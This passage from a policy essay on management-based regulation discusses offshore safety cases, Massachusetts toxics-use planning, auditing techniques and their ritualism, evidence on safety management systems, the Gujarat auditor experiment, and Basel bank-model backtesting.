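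The duty should also specify when the firm must revise its plan. Fixed dates are easy to enforce, but a plant can change completely between them. The drafter should therefore also name events that require a revision, such as a new process, an accident or a near miss. If the wording lets the firm decide which changes are "significant", the firm will probably classify few of them that way.

### Approval and audit offshore

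Britain and the United States each rewrote their offshore rules after a disaster, but made different choices about approval. In July 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Workers had started a pump without knowing that its safety valve was away for maintenance. The platform had a written permit system that should have prevented this, but Lord Cullen's public inquiry found in 1990 that people often did not follow it. Cullen recommended that every operator submit a "safety case", a documented argument that its major hazards were under control, and Britain made this a legal requirement in 1992. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, the United States required a management system that the oil industry had previously recommended to its members.

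| | Britain: safety case | United States: safety and environmental management system |
|---|---|---|
| What the firm writes | For each installation, a case that it has identified the major accident hazards and reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable | A management programme with set elements, such as hazard analysis, control of changes and training |
| Approval | The regulator must accept the case before the installation can operate | None before operations start |
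| Later checks | Government inspectors compare the installation with its safety case | An audit within two years and then every three; the operator reports the results and how it will correct any faults |
| Must the firm follow it? | Yes; departing from the procedures is an offence, with a defence if following them would have been less safe and there was no time to revise the case | Yes |
| What triggers revision | Material changes, and a thorough review at least every five years | Audit findings, and changes to equipment, procedures or staff |

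The British operator has to persuade the regulator before it starts, so a vague safety case can delay it. The American operator can start with a vague programme, and auditors have to find the weakness later. At first the operator's own qualified staff could do the audits, but a 2013 revision required an accredited outside body to lead them, though the operator still pays.

The British design is better where the regulator can staff it, because a serious fault is cheapest to correct before anyone is working on the platform. It would have been hard to copy quickly in the United States, where the regulator had far more facilities to oversee. If a regulator accepts safety cases without understanding them, its review provides no real check, yet the operator can cite the acceptance as proof of safety. Nobody has reliably measured which regime prevents more accidents, and the comparison is difficult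 because the two countries differ in their waters, the age and number of their platforms, and the other rules that apply.

### Planning without a duty to act

The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 is a much weaker design, in which a firm has to plan but not to act. According to MassDEP's *Toxics Use Reduction Plan and Plan Update Guidance* (2024), the state environment department's manual for companies, the law covers firms in certain industries, including mining and manufacturing, that have at least ten full-time workers and use more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical. For most chemicals, the threshold is 25,000 pounds a year if the firm makes or processes the chemical and 10,000 pounds for any other use.

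Plans are due on 1 July of every even-numbered year. Six months earlier, the company must tell all its employees about the upcoming plan and ask them for ideas, because people on the production line often know where a chemical is wasted. For each production unit, the company diagrams the process, accounts for how much of the chemical goes in and where it ends up, and works out what using it costs. It then looks for ways to use or waste less. It cannot count a cut in production, because the law measures reductions per unit of product, or a switch to something more toxic.

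The Code of Massachusetts Regulations makes the results easy to check. Unless an option is clearly unsuitable, the company must calculate how much the option would reduce waste and use of the chemical. If the company adopts the option, it must give the costs, the savings and a schedule. It may reject even a cheap and effective substitute, but must describe the option and give the reason in writing. A company that later abandons its own schedule must explain why in the next plan, and MassDEP promises not to take enforcement action if the company can show it made an effort.

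Certified planners do most of the reviewing in place of the department. Under the Code of Massachusetts Regulations' *Certification of Toxics Use Reduction and Resource Conservation Plans*, a planner may certify a plan only if, in his or her independent professional judgment, it meets the rules and shows a good-faith and reasonable effort to find and evaluate options. The planner and a senior manager both sign under penalty of law. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 12*, part of the Act, a planner can qualify by taking a course and an exam or by having two years' relevant experience. Some planners hold a limited certificate that lets them certify plans only for their own employer. They know the plant well, but it is hard for them to judge their employer's plan independently.

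The full plan stays at the plant, where the department's inspectors can read it. The public sees only a summary of the options the company has considered, chosen and already carried out, and the changes it expects in toxics use and waste. The company can ask to keep parts of the summary confidential. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 11* now lets a company that has completed one plan and two updates switch to an environmental management system, or alternate toxics plans with plans for conserving resources such as water and energy.

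Firms sometimes fail to meet even the basic requirements for a plan. *TUR Plan Requirements* (2013), a set of training slides from the state-backed Toxics Use Reduction Institute (TURI), lists common defects: late employee notices, missing projections of use and waste, and no mention of company policies that encourage or discourage reductions. A reviewer can spot these defects because the rules are specific, but it is much harder to spot a good option that the company never listed.

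### What the planning laws achieved

Massachusetts was one of 14 states with laws of this kind in the 1990s. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) used the differences between states to estimate the fall in toxic releases mentioned earlier. Bennear also compared plants' pollution prevention and the number of chemicals they reported to the federal Toxics Release Inventory, and found that plants under a planning law were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. Because the comparison is with plants elsewhere over the same years, a general national decline cannot explain the result.

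Changes in reporting might explain part of it. Plants report their own releases, and only for chemicals they use in large enough amounts. Suppose a plant uses 10,400 pounds of a solvent and releases 4,000 pounds of it. If it cuts both by 5 per cent, its use falls below a 10,000-pound threshold and it can stop reporting. Its recorded releases drop from 4,000 pounds to zero, although it still releases 3,800. In Massachusetts, a plant below the threshold also doesn't have to plan for that chemical. So it was important for Bennear to look at the number of chemicals reported as well as the pounds released. The increase in source reduction is some evidence that plants changed what they did, though plants report source reduction themselves too.

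Planning can also change how well a plant measures its releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. A plant that traces its chemicals carefully for the first time may discover leaks it had never counted. The data would then make a planning law look less effective than it was.

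Two other explanations are harder to rule out. States that passed these laws may have had voters, companies or regulators who were already pushing harder to reduce pollution. The laws also did more than require plans. Massachusetts charges companies an annual fee that depends partly on how many listed chemicals they use, and gives them free, confidential technical help. A company might stop using a chemical to avoid the fee and the paperwork, even if its plan contained no useful ideas.

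The simplest explanation for the loss of statistical significance after six years is that firms found the cheap savings in their first plans and then ran out of them. MassDEP's manual has a section for plants with no new options, and the agency notes that an update may take little time if the production process has not changed. But an effect can also lose significance because the estimate becomes less precise or because plants in other states catch up, so the loss of significance does not show that the early reductions were reversed.

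Later evidence points to a smaller gain. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* followed nearly 6,500 plants over 16 years and found that state pollution prevention programmes cut releases by 11 to 15 per cent. These programmes are "voluntary" in that they do not legally require a plant to pollute less. The study covered a different mix of programmes from Bennear's, so its result does not refute the earlier one, but a drafter would be wise to expect a gain nearer the lower figure. Massachusetts has kept its law, and MassDEP (2025) described the planning requirement as ongoing.

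None of this evidence covers explosions or blowouts. A plan to waste less solvent can pay for itself within a few years because the factory buys less solvent, but a safety valve that prevents one explosion in a century may never save money for the managers who install it. For hazards like that, a drafter should copy the Massachusetts rules on what a plan must contain but also require the firm to carry out the plan.

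### A clause that an auditor can test

Some duties are so loosely worded that nobody can tell whether a firm is complying until something goes wrong. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* recounts how New Zealand replaced its detailed building rules with performance rules. Builders tried cheaper materials, and neither they nor the regulators had enough experience to know whether these would keep water out. The materials let water in, and several thousand homes and apartment buildings were later found to be at risk of collapse.

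A duty to manage risk can fail in the same way. Here is an invented clause for a coal mine:

> The operator shall regularly review the risk of roof falls and take appropriate measures to reduce it.

An operator who holds a ten-minute meeting every other year can claim to have complied. "Regularly" has no date, "review" has no content, and the operator can hire an expert to testify that almost any measure was "appropriate". This is the "true and fair" problem again. The Massachusetts rules suggest a better version:

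1. The operator shall review roof safety in each working section by 1 March every year, and within 14 days of any unplanned roof fall.
2. The review shall list every roof fall and roof hazard in the mine's records since the last review, and every precaution that a miner or a member of the safety staff has proposed in writing.
3. For each precaution, the operator shall estimate the cost and how many of the listed falls and hazards it would have prevented, and shall show the calculation.
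4. For each precaution it adopts, the operator shall name the person responsible and a completion date. For each one it rejects, it shall give the reason.
5. The operator shall complete each adopted precaution by its date, unless the agency has agreed in writing to a later one.
6. If the agency finds the reason for a rejection inadequate, it may order the operator to take the precaution.

An auditor can pick ten hazards from the book that miners fill in before each shift and look for them in the review. She can ask the miners what they proposed and check whether the review includes it. She can redo a calculation, then go underground and look for a precaution that the operator has marked as complete. Any of these checks can show that the operator has broken the rule without relying on a definition of "appropriate".

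Massachusetts leaves out the last two items. Without item 6, an operator could comply fully while rejecting every precaution, as long as it gave a reason for each. Even with item 6, the operator could treat the review as a formality and fill it with copied text, so the agency needs someone who can recognise a bad reason.

The new clause also gives the operator a motive to leave hazards out of its hazard book, because unrecorded hazards never reach the review. The agency can reduce this problem by continuing to ignore recorded hazards that the operator has already fixed and adding a penalty for serious unrecorded hazards that its inspectors find underground.

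## Auditing the system without doing the firm's work

A firm can meet every item of a well-written clause on paper alone, so an auditor has to check in person. If the auditor found the firm's hazards for it, the firm would have less reason to look for them itself. An auditor who notices a missing guard on a machine should therefore ask why the firm's staff hadn't noticed it, and leave them to search for other hazards.

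### Following a hazard through the firm

Suppose an auditor is about to visit an offshore platform. Before she opens the firm's risk analysis, she lists what she thinks could kill people there. Then she compares her list with the analysis. If the firm left something out, she asks how it decided to, since it may have a good reason. She also marks the assumptions she can check later, such as that the crew can close a certain valve within two minutes.

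She can't follow every hazard in a few days, so she picks three or four that could kill many people. At least one should be one the firm rates as unlikely, because the firm has probably prepared best for the hazards at the top of its list. She doesn't tell the firm her choices in advance.

One of the hazards she is checking is that workers might start a pump while its safety valve is away for maintenance, as they did on Piper Alpha. According to the firm's analysis, a permit system prevents this. Before anyone removes a valve, a supervisor signs a permit, a worker locks the pump's switch, and each shift tells the next one about it. The auditor takes some recent permits and goes to look at the pumps. She also walks around the platform, picks some equipment that has been taken apart, and asks for its permit. If she started only from the permits, she would miss any job done without one.

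The more jobs she checks, the more likely she is to find a failure. If workers forget the lock on one job in ten, a random sample of 10 jobs has a 65 per cent chance of including at least one such job, and a sample of 30 has a 96 per cent chance. If they forget it on one job in a hundred, even a sample of 30 has only a 26 per cent chance. She can therefore show that a control often fails, but not that it always works.

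Next she asks people at several levels what they do if they come on shift and find a pump without its lock. The manager will probably describe the procedure, while a mechanic may describe what really happens. She should choose whom to interview herself and talk to them in private. She should also ask when somebody last stopped a job because it was unsafe, and what happened to that person.

She then tests some of the controls. She can set off an alarm and time the response. If the platform manager agrees and the pump is safely disconnected, she can submit a permit application with the wrong valve number and see whether anyone rejects it. The understrength drug samples tested controls in the same way, but government inspectors had no authority to plant them. A drafter who wants inspectors to run such tests should give them that power in the law.

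Finally, she follows up on the last audit report. Suppose it recorded a missing lock on pump 3, and the firm has marked the problem as solved. She checks pumps 3 to 8. If only pump 3 has a new lock, the firm has fixed that pump without changing its system. She also asks what faults the firm has found by itself since the last audit, because it is worrying if a firm running a busy platform has found none.

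### Testing what the firm claims

Miners can install every bolt in the roof plan and still be in danger if the plan is based on wrong assumptions about the rock. An auditor who shares those assumptions will miss the error. The regulator therefore also needs to test some products, and it learns more from each test if the firm has to predict the result first.

The firm in the earlier example has internal checks that are supposed to leave flaws in only 4 per cent of its products. The regulator tests 100 of them at random and finds 12 with flaws. If the firm's figure were right, a sample of that size would contain 12 or more flawed products less than once in a thousand tries. The regulator now knows that the checks don't work as claimed, and it can make the firm find out why.

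Testing a small sample also leaves the firm with most of its reason to do the work. The firm dropped its internal checks when the free laboratory tested every product. If the laboratory tests only one product in twenty, the checks save 4.63 per product, more than the 3 they cost, so the firm keeps them. Testing this few products does little to protect customers directly, but it is enough to expose a firm whose figures are wrong.

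### Systems that don't reach the workforce

*Is enforced self-regulation a form of risk taking?* (Hutter, 2001) uses railway health and safety as a test case. A government that relies on a railway's own safety system takes the risk that the system won't reach the people who work on the track. Head office can have a policy, a safety department and manuals that have little effect on what a track gang does at night.

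Gunningham and Sinclair saw this happen in Australian mining. They visited 13 mines belonging to two companies and held 151 private interviews with everyone from general managers to miners. The first company, which they call Minerals Inc, had introduced detailed safety standards about seven years earlier, backed by audits and an electronic database. They ranked five of its mines using five years of injury figures and internal audit scores. Although all five worked under the same standards, the worst did about twice as badly as the best. Mistrust between workers and managers was very high at all three low-ranked mines and much lower at the two high-ranked ones.

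Mistrust undermined the system. Miners didn't report incidents because they thought they might get into trouble. Some ignored the safety procedures because they believed the procedures were there to protect management.

Much of the system also depended on the deputies, the lowest level of underground management, who had come up from the crews and spent nearly the whole day with them. A deputy who enforced the rules risked losing his friends. Several had also been humiliated by their supervisors after making a safety decision that reduced production. For many of them, it was prudent to have as little to do with the system as possible.

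At the second company, Coal Company, the problem was in the corporate leadership. The company had left safety to its individual mines until growth, pressure from other companies and new government rules pushed it towards common standards. One corporate leader admitted, "I do not have a head for safety management systems." Some mine managers had already reached the same conclusion, and one expected to ignore the new standards.

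The best mines had a few things in common that an auditor can ask about. At one, the manager had shut down the whole mine, at great expense, to deal with a safety problem. Workers accepted a refusal if the manager had looked into their complaint and explained why. Miners usually resent programmes in which people observe each other's behaviour, but at one mine they welcomed the idea because a group of respected miners had helped to set it up.

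The companies helped choose the mines, deliberately including good and bad ones, so the sample can't show how common these problems are. It is also hard to separate cause from effect, because frequent accidents give workers good reason to distrust managers. *A Cluster of Mistrust*, a later study by Gunningham and Sinclair of 10 coal mines in three companies, again found that mistrust harmed safety, but it was also case study research.

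More auditing may make mistrust worse. Some middle managers at Minerals Inc refused to report safety actions because they saw the requirement as an attempt to control them. Falk and Kosfeld found the same hidden cost of control in an experiment, but at Minerals Inc it could lead to someone's death.

### Rewarding what an auditor can see

At one of the mines, workers had to fill in a card analysing the risks at the start of each shift and before each new job. Miners readily admitted that they often took a week's worth of cards home and filled them in ahead of time, which an auditor who only counted the cards would have missed. They also complained that managers gave them no time for the cards and got angry if they stopped work to complete one.

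Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, has made the general case against this kind of checking. According to a summary by LSE, Power found that governments had moved from direct control to overseeing organisations' own controls, and that organisations adopted performance measures to become "auditable". In *The Audit Society*, Power (1999) argues that audits impose their own values on an organisation and often have unintended harmful effects. In a mine, an auditor can count cards much more easily than she can judge whether a miner thought about the job before starting it, and if the mine's score depends on the cards, managers will make sure they are filled in whether or not the miners did that thinking.

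Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, answers critics who asked how these effects persist. Power's explanation, developed in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, is that keeping an audit trail shapes the habits of the people who keep it. This would explain why auditing keeps growing even though so many people complain about it.

Audits can be designed to look past the documents. *The Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Management Systems* (Robson, Clarke and colleagues, 2005), a review for the Institute for Work & Health in Toronto, describes one such audit at small and medium-sized metal manufacturers in Sydney. The auditors read documents, watched people work and interviewed a range of staff, then returned six to eight months later. The average score had risen by nine points out of 100, and 15 of the 16 companies had improved. The companies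 that managed to change had usually put someone in charge of the changes and drawn up a plan, so the audit may have led them to put more effort into safety.

But the audit consisted of 77 closed questions, and the study used the audit score to measure success. The companies may have become safer, or they may have learned what the auditors would ask, so the study could serve as an example for Power's argument.

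Firms find it harder to prepare for an auditor who chooses which hazards to follow. But two auditors may choose different hazards and reach different conclusions about the same firm, which seems unfair to the firm and is awkward to defend in court. A regulator can compare firms using a short list of fixed questions and also let the auditor choose a few hazards on the day. Power's criticism is a good reason to distrust audit scores, but it doesn't show that firms would manage their risks better without audits.

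An auditor can look for signs of ritualism. Most of the signs below appeared in the mines Gunningham and Sinclair studied. Each can have an innocent explanation, so each needs a second check.

| What the auditor sees | Innocent explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Risk cards with identical wording, or dated before the job | The job really is the same every day | Ask a worker what was different about the last job, then read the card |
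| Long-overdue safety actions | The firm is waiting for a part | See how long the firm waits for parts that production needs |
| The same finding in one audit after another | The problem is hard to solve | Ask who had the money and authority to solve it |
| Very few reports of near misses | There were few near misses | Ask the crew, in private, about the last one |
| A supervisor who can't explain the procedure he signed | He is new | Ask who trained him, and when |
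| Readings that bunch just below a legal limit | The firm spends only what it must to comply | Repeat the measurement without warning |

It would be a mistake to turn this table into a score. Firms would soon learn to vary the wording on their cards.

### What safety management systems have achieved

Case studies can show how a safety system fails, but they can't measure how often such systems succeed. Robson and colleagues searched for studies that could and found 4,807 records, of which 18 were relevant and only nine were good enough to use. Four of the nine covered voluntary systems and five covered systems required by law, but no study compared the two directly.

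All four voluntary studies found improvements, including the one of Sydney metal manufacturers. In another, an Australian regional airline tried a safety programme at one site for eight months. Staff there could take concerns to a safety manager, met in groups to identify hazards, and could report hazards confidentially. A second site had only the confidential reporting. Staff at the first site submitted 48 hazard reports and the airline acted on 13 hazards, compared with nine reports and no recorded action at the second. The numbers are encouraging because they measure whether the firm was finding and dealing with its own hazards, although the first site already had the better safety culture when the trial began.

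The other two studies looked at the cost of workplace injury insurance. A hospital in Winnipeg reorganised its safety work around better records and risk assessment, and its premium rate fell by 23 per cent between 1990 and 1995, while the average rate in Manitoba fell by 7 per cent. A council near Melbourne cut its premiums from 4 per cent of pay to 1.9 per cent in about three years, but it was also introducing quality and environmental systems around the same time, so its safety system may not explain the whole reduction.

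These results are hard to apply to firms that don't want a safety system, because two thirds of the metal manufacturers the researchers approached refused to take part. Robson and colleagues also suspected that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

Norway provides the best-known test of a legal duty. After an oil rig disaster killed 123 workers in 1980, systematic safety management spread through Norway's offshore industry, and in 1992 the government extended it to every enterprise in the country, whatever its size. The *Internal Control Regulations*, published by the labour inspectorate Arbeidstilsynet, require employers to set up internal control together with their employees and adapt it to the size and risks of the business.

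A telephone survey of 2,092 enterprises a year later found that only 8 per cent had put the system fully in place. Two thirds hadn't started, and more than half of those had never heard of the rule. Saksvik, Torvatn and Nytrø (2003), in *Systematic occupational health and safety work in Norway*, report that the share meeting the requirements rose to 42 per cent in 1996 and 47 per cent in 1999, when another 39 per cent were working on it. (Robson and colleagues give 45 per cent for 1996.) The smallest businesses lagged. Saksvik and colleagues credit part of the success to the authorities' steady support for the rule over a decade. But most respondents to the first survey were managers describing their own firms, and managers are reluctant to tell a telephone interviewer that they are breaking the law.

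The evidence that the Norwegian rule made work safer is weak. In the first survey, 58 per cent of the firms that answered questions about its effects said that their documentation had improved, and 46 per cent reported more or better risk assessment. Firms that had done more to implement the rule were more likely to report falling absence from work, but the researchers found no significant link between implementation and accidents. The figures ran only to mid-1992, six months after the rule took effect.

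A later study covered workers at 237 Norwegian car repair garages. Where the manager rated the garage's system as well established, workers reported slightly fewer muscle and joint symptoms. The researchers also counted how many parts of the system each garage had, such as a safety deputy, but this count was not significantly related to symptoms. Neither measure was significantly related to sick leave. Perhaps good managers have both healthier workers and more confidence in their systems.

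Ontario offers a better comparison. A 1979 law required joint safety committees of workers and managers in firms with more than 20 employees, but important parts did not apply to shops. Researchers followed 637 workplaces from 1976 to 1989 and estimated that the law cut injuries that led to time off work by about 18 per cent in manufacturing, with no significant effect in retail. Changes in the accident compensation system may have affected the result, and the law required much less than a modern safety management system involves.

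The last of the five studies, from Quebec, found that productivity grew faster in industries where more firms had adopted the prevention programmes that the law required. This suggests that the programmes had some economic benefit as well as a cost, but the data covered whole industries, so they can't show that the firms with programmes were the ones that gained.

Robson, Clarke and colleagues (2007) concluded in their review, *Effectiveness of occupational health and safety management system interventions*, that the evidence was too weak to recommend for or against safety management systems, even though all nine studies were favourable. The Centre for Reviews and Dissemination, a British body that appraised medical and health reviews, found the review generally well done and thought its caution fitted the evidence.

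Later reviewers have had similar trouble. *Effects of authorities' efforts to improve work environment and health*, a Norwegian review, found mostly North American, observational studies and called for experiments in Norway or its neighbours. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025) describes RAND Europe's review of 53 earlier reviews. That review was difficult because researchers in different fields analyse safety measures in very different ways.

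Garshol, Emberland and colleagues have since run the sort of experiment that the Norwegian review wanted, reported in *The effect of the Labour Inspection Authority's regulatory tools on compliance*. They divided municipal home-care services into a group that was inspected, a group that attended guidance workshops and a group that got neither. Inspectors visited all of them 24 to 30 months later and counted violations. The inspected services complied better than those that got neither, but the workshops had no significant effect. An outside check can thus change what an organisation does two years later. The experiment doesn't show whether the inspected services had become better at finding problems that no inspector had pointed out.

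This evidence suggests that when a regulator requires safety management systems, many firms will slowly adopt them and injuries may fall. The studies of voluntary adoption show that willing organisations can do well. But a legal duty also has to work on unwilling firms, and the quality of the audit matters most for them.

### Who audits and who pays

In many industries, including American offshore drilling, the firm pays its own auditor. An auditor who finds too many problems may not be hired again.

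The Indian state of Gujarat had this arrangement for pollution. From 1996, certain plants with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and sent a report to the state's pollution board. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could disqualify them for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

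The board thought the reports were useless and barely read them. Manufacturers sued to end the scheme on the grounds that the board did nothing with the results. According to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016), the manufacturers lost in 2010, when the court told the board to act on the reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to try something different. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years. There were four changes:

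1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

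If each plant independently has a one-in-five chance of a recheck, an auditor who invents the readings for ten plants has an 89 per cent chance of having at least one of them rechecked.

The researchers also sent engineers to some of the plants under the old rules and found that the old audits were badly wrong. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit for dust and soot from boilers, but the engineers found that 59 per cent were over it. Auditors put 73 per cent of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the engineers found only 19 per cent in that range. The auditors even overstated pollution at some very clean plants, presumably because writing down a safe number was cheaper than measuring.

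Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut such false reports by 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. This suggests the improvement came at least partly from better incentives for the same auditors, not just from recruiting more honest ones.

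About six months after the last audits, the plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group contributed to the result. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

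The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because some plants were so far over the limits that they could make a large cut and still be in violation. For organic waste in water, one standard deviation was nearly seven times the limit at plants whose waste water got no further treatment. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The board kept its harshest penalties for these plants, and honest reports might have changed nothing without them.

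The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the changes also depend on each other. A plant can still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody rechecks the readings, and an auditor who depends on plants for future work may go easy on them even with rechecks.

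Gujarat adopted part of the package. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, the board issued new guidelines in 2015 that require random assignment of auditors. 3ie adds that the board's revised scheme cited the study. Both organisations have an interest in the reform's success, since 3ie helped fund the experiment and the four researchers belong to J-PAL, a research network.

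These auditors were mainly measuring pollution, which is closer to testing a product than auditing a system. A second team can put a probe in the same chimney ten days later and compare the readings. A judgement about a platform's permit system is harder to check by repeating it, because two honest auditors may disagree. But much of a system audit consists of facts that a second auditor can check. She can ask the mechanics whether anyone interviewed them, look for the lock on pump 4, and trace one of the same hazards again from the beginning. The regulator should assign both auditors, pay them enough to spend days on the platform, and reward them for accuracy. It should not pay them for each fault they find, because they would soon be looking for faults that the firm should find itself.

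## Checking the firm's own risk figures: evidence from banks

A bank's estimate of how much it could lose next week is harder to check than a pollution reading, which a second engineer can take again at the same chimney. The bank's estimate is a prediction, and the bank knows more than anyone else about what it owns. Bank regulators have nevertheless relied on such estimates since the 1990s, and researchers have unusually good data on what banks do when their own risk figures determine how much capital they need.

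### Why regulators accepted banks' models

A bank gets most of its funding by borrowing, including from its depositors. The rest is capital, which belongs to the shareholders and absorbs losses first. Governments insure deposits and sometimes rescue whole banks, so shareholders don't bear the full cost of a failure and tend to want less capital than is good for everyone else. Regulators therefore set a minimum level of capital.

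The first international agreement on minimum capital for banks, Basel I of 1988, sorted assets into a few groups with fixed risk weights between 0 and 100 per cent. At the 100 per cent weight, a bank needed $80,000 of capital for a $1 million loan, whether the borrower was thriving or nearly bankrupt. Weaker borrowers paid more interest, so the rule gave banks a reason to prefer lending to them.

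In 1993 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors that writes international banking standards, proposed another fixed scheme for market risk, the risk of losing money when prices move. Banks asked to use their own models instead. According to the BIS (the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee), the 1996 rules allowed this only if banks met strict standards for managing risk. A bank needed its supervisor's approval, a risk control unit independent of the traders, and regular comparisons of the model's predictions with actual results. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) reports that American banks' trading portfolios grew from 2.5 per cent of their assets in the early 1990s to 10 per cent, or about $2 trillion, in 2017.

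Basel II extended the idea to ordinary lending. When Germany introduced it in 2007, a bank could keep fixed weights or apply to use its own estimates of each borrower's chance of default. A bank that chose its own estimates had to submit a plan for moving all its loans to the new system, usually within five years. Before supervisors approved a model for a group of loans, the bank had to show that it had used the model in its own business for at least three years and that the model measured risk well. After approval, the bank had to validate the model every year and correct it if its predictions didn't match the defaults. Many banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters in total, so a supervisor could not know each model as well as its designers did.

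### The 1996 backtest

A market risk model produces a "value at risk", a loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sets out a way to check it. Every quarter, the bank counts its "exceptions", the days in the past year on which it lost more than the value at risk. A year has about 250 trading days, so a correct model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average.

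Even a correct model has about an 11 per cent chance of five or more exceptions in a year of 250 trading days, if the days are independent. The chance of no exceptions is 0.99 to the power of 250, or 8.1 per cent. The chances of exactly one, two, three and four exceptions are 20.5, 25.7, 21.5 and 13.4 per cent. The chance of four or fewer is therefore 89.2 per cent.

The same calculation gives the chance that a poor model passes. The bank's capital requirement for market risk was its ten-day value at risk times a multiplier that started at three and rose with the number of exceptions.

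| Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Correct model (covers 99% of days) | Covers 98% | Covers 97% | Covers 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green zone: 0 to 4 | 3 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| Yellow zone: 5 to 9 | 3.4 to 3.85 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% | 19.0% |
| Red zone: 10 or more | 4 | Under 0.1% | 3.0% | 22.1% | 80.5% |

A model therefore has a 44 per cent chance of staying in the green zone even if the bank's losses exceed its figure twice as often as they should. If profits and losses follow a normal distribution, a model that covers 97 per cent of days instead of 99 per cent gives a value at risk that is about a fifth too low.

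No single pass mark would solve this. If the committee failed every model with seven or more exceptions, it would wrongly fail 1.4 per cent of correct models, but it would pass 37.5 per cent of models that cover only 97 per cent of days. The committee chose three zones so that its response could match the strength of the evidence.

In the yellow zone, the bank's multiplier goes up unless the bank proves that its model is sound. The bank should explain every exception. If an overseas office reported its positions incorrectly, or a computer divided by 250 instead of 225, the multiplier should rise and the bank has to fix the mistake. Sudden market turmoil that nearly every model failed to predict is a better excuse. In the red zone, the increase is almost automatic.

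The bank also has to choose the right results to compare with the model's predictions. Steady fee income can hide a bad model by offsetting trading losses, while trades made during the day can cause a loss that the model wasn't designed to predict. The committee therefore urged banks to run the test on their actual results and again on the results they would have had if their positions hadn't changed.

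The test works only for losses that are fairly common. Suppose a model predicts the loss that a bank should exceed on one day in a thousand. If the model is correct, the bank has a 78 per cent chance of going a year without exceeding that loss, but the chance is still 37 per cent if the bank's true rate of exceeding it is four times the predicted rate.

### What the penalty is worth

The higher multiplier gives a bank less reason to report its risk honestly than it seems to. Suppose a bank's ten-day results follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $100 million. Its true value at risk is $233 million, and it must hold three times that, $699 million, in capital. If it reports only $188 million, which covers 97 per cent of outcomes, its capital requirement immediately falls by $135 million, to $564 million.

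Any penalty comes later. Even in the red zone, the bank needs four times $188 million, or $752 million, only 8 per cent more than an honest bank. If supervisors always applied the increases, the dishonest bank's requirement would average about $683 million over all possible exception counts. That is slightly less than the average of about $711 million for an honest bank, which would sometimes face an increase through bad luck.

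This happens because the committee chose the increases to bring a poor model roughly back to the 99 per cent standard. The increases correct the capital requirement but don't punish the bank for using a poor model. The supervisor has a stronger threat, since it can stop the bank from using the model.

The Basel Committee now lists its 1996 paper as superseded. Its current market risk standard, from 2019, bases capital on "expected shortfall", the average loss in the worst 2.5 per cent of outcomes, so a bank must now account for the size of its worst losses. The standard keeps the bank-wide exception count, with a multiplier that rises from 1.5 to 2, so the maximum increase is still a third. But each trading desk now also has its own backtest, and a desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99 per cent level must go back to the standard formula. The committee can't make law, and countries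 have adopted the new standard at different speeds and with their own changes.

### What banks reported

Under Basel II, German banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, which makes it possible to compare different banks' risk estimates for the same company. For example, a company might have a loan at one bank that has moved to the new system and a loan at another that is still awaiting approval to move. Both banks estimate the chance that the company will default within a year, but a lower estimate reduces the required capital only at the first bank.

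Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, made this comparison using the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of 1,603 German banks, 45 had chosen the new system. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 per cent lower than those that didn't. This lowered the capital requirement for a typical loan by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 per cent.

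The banks seem to have known that the loans were risky. They charged higher interest on the loans covered by the new system, even though they reported lower chances of default. The underestimates are also hard to explain as honest error because Behn and colleagues found that they were larger at banks short of capital, and for safer-looking companies, where a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital.

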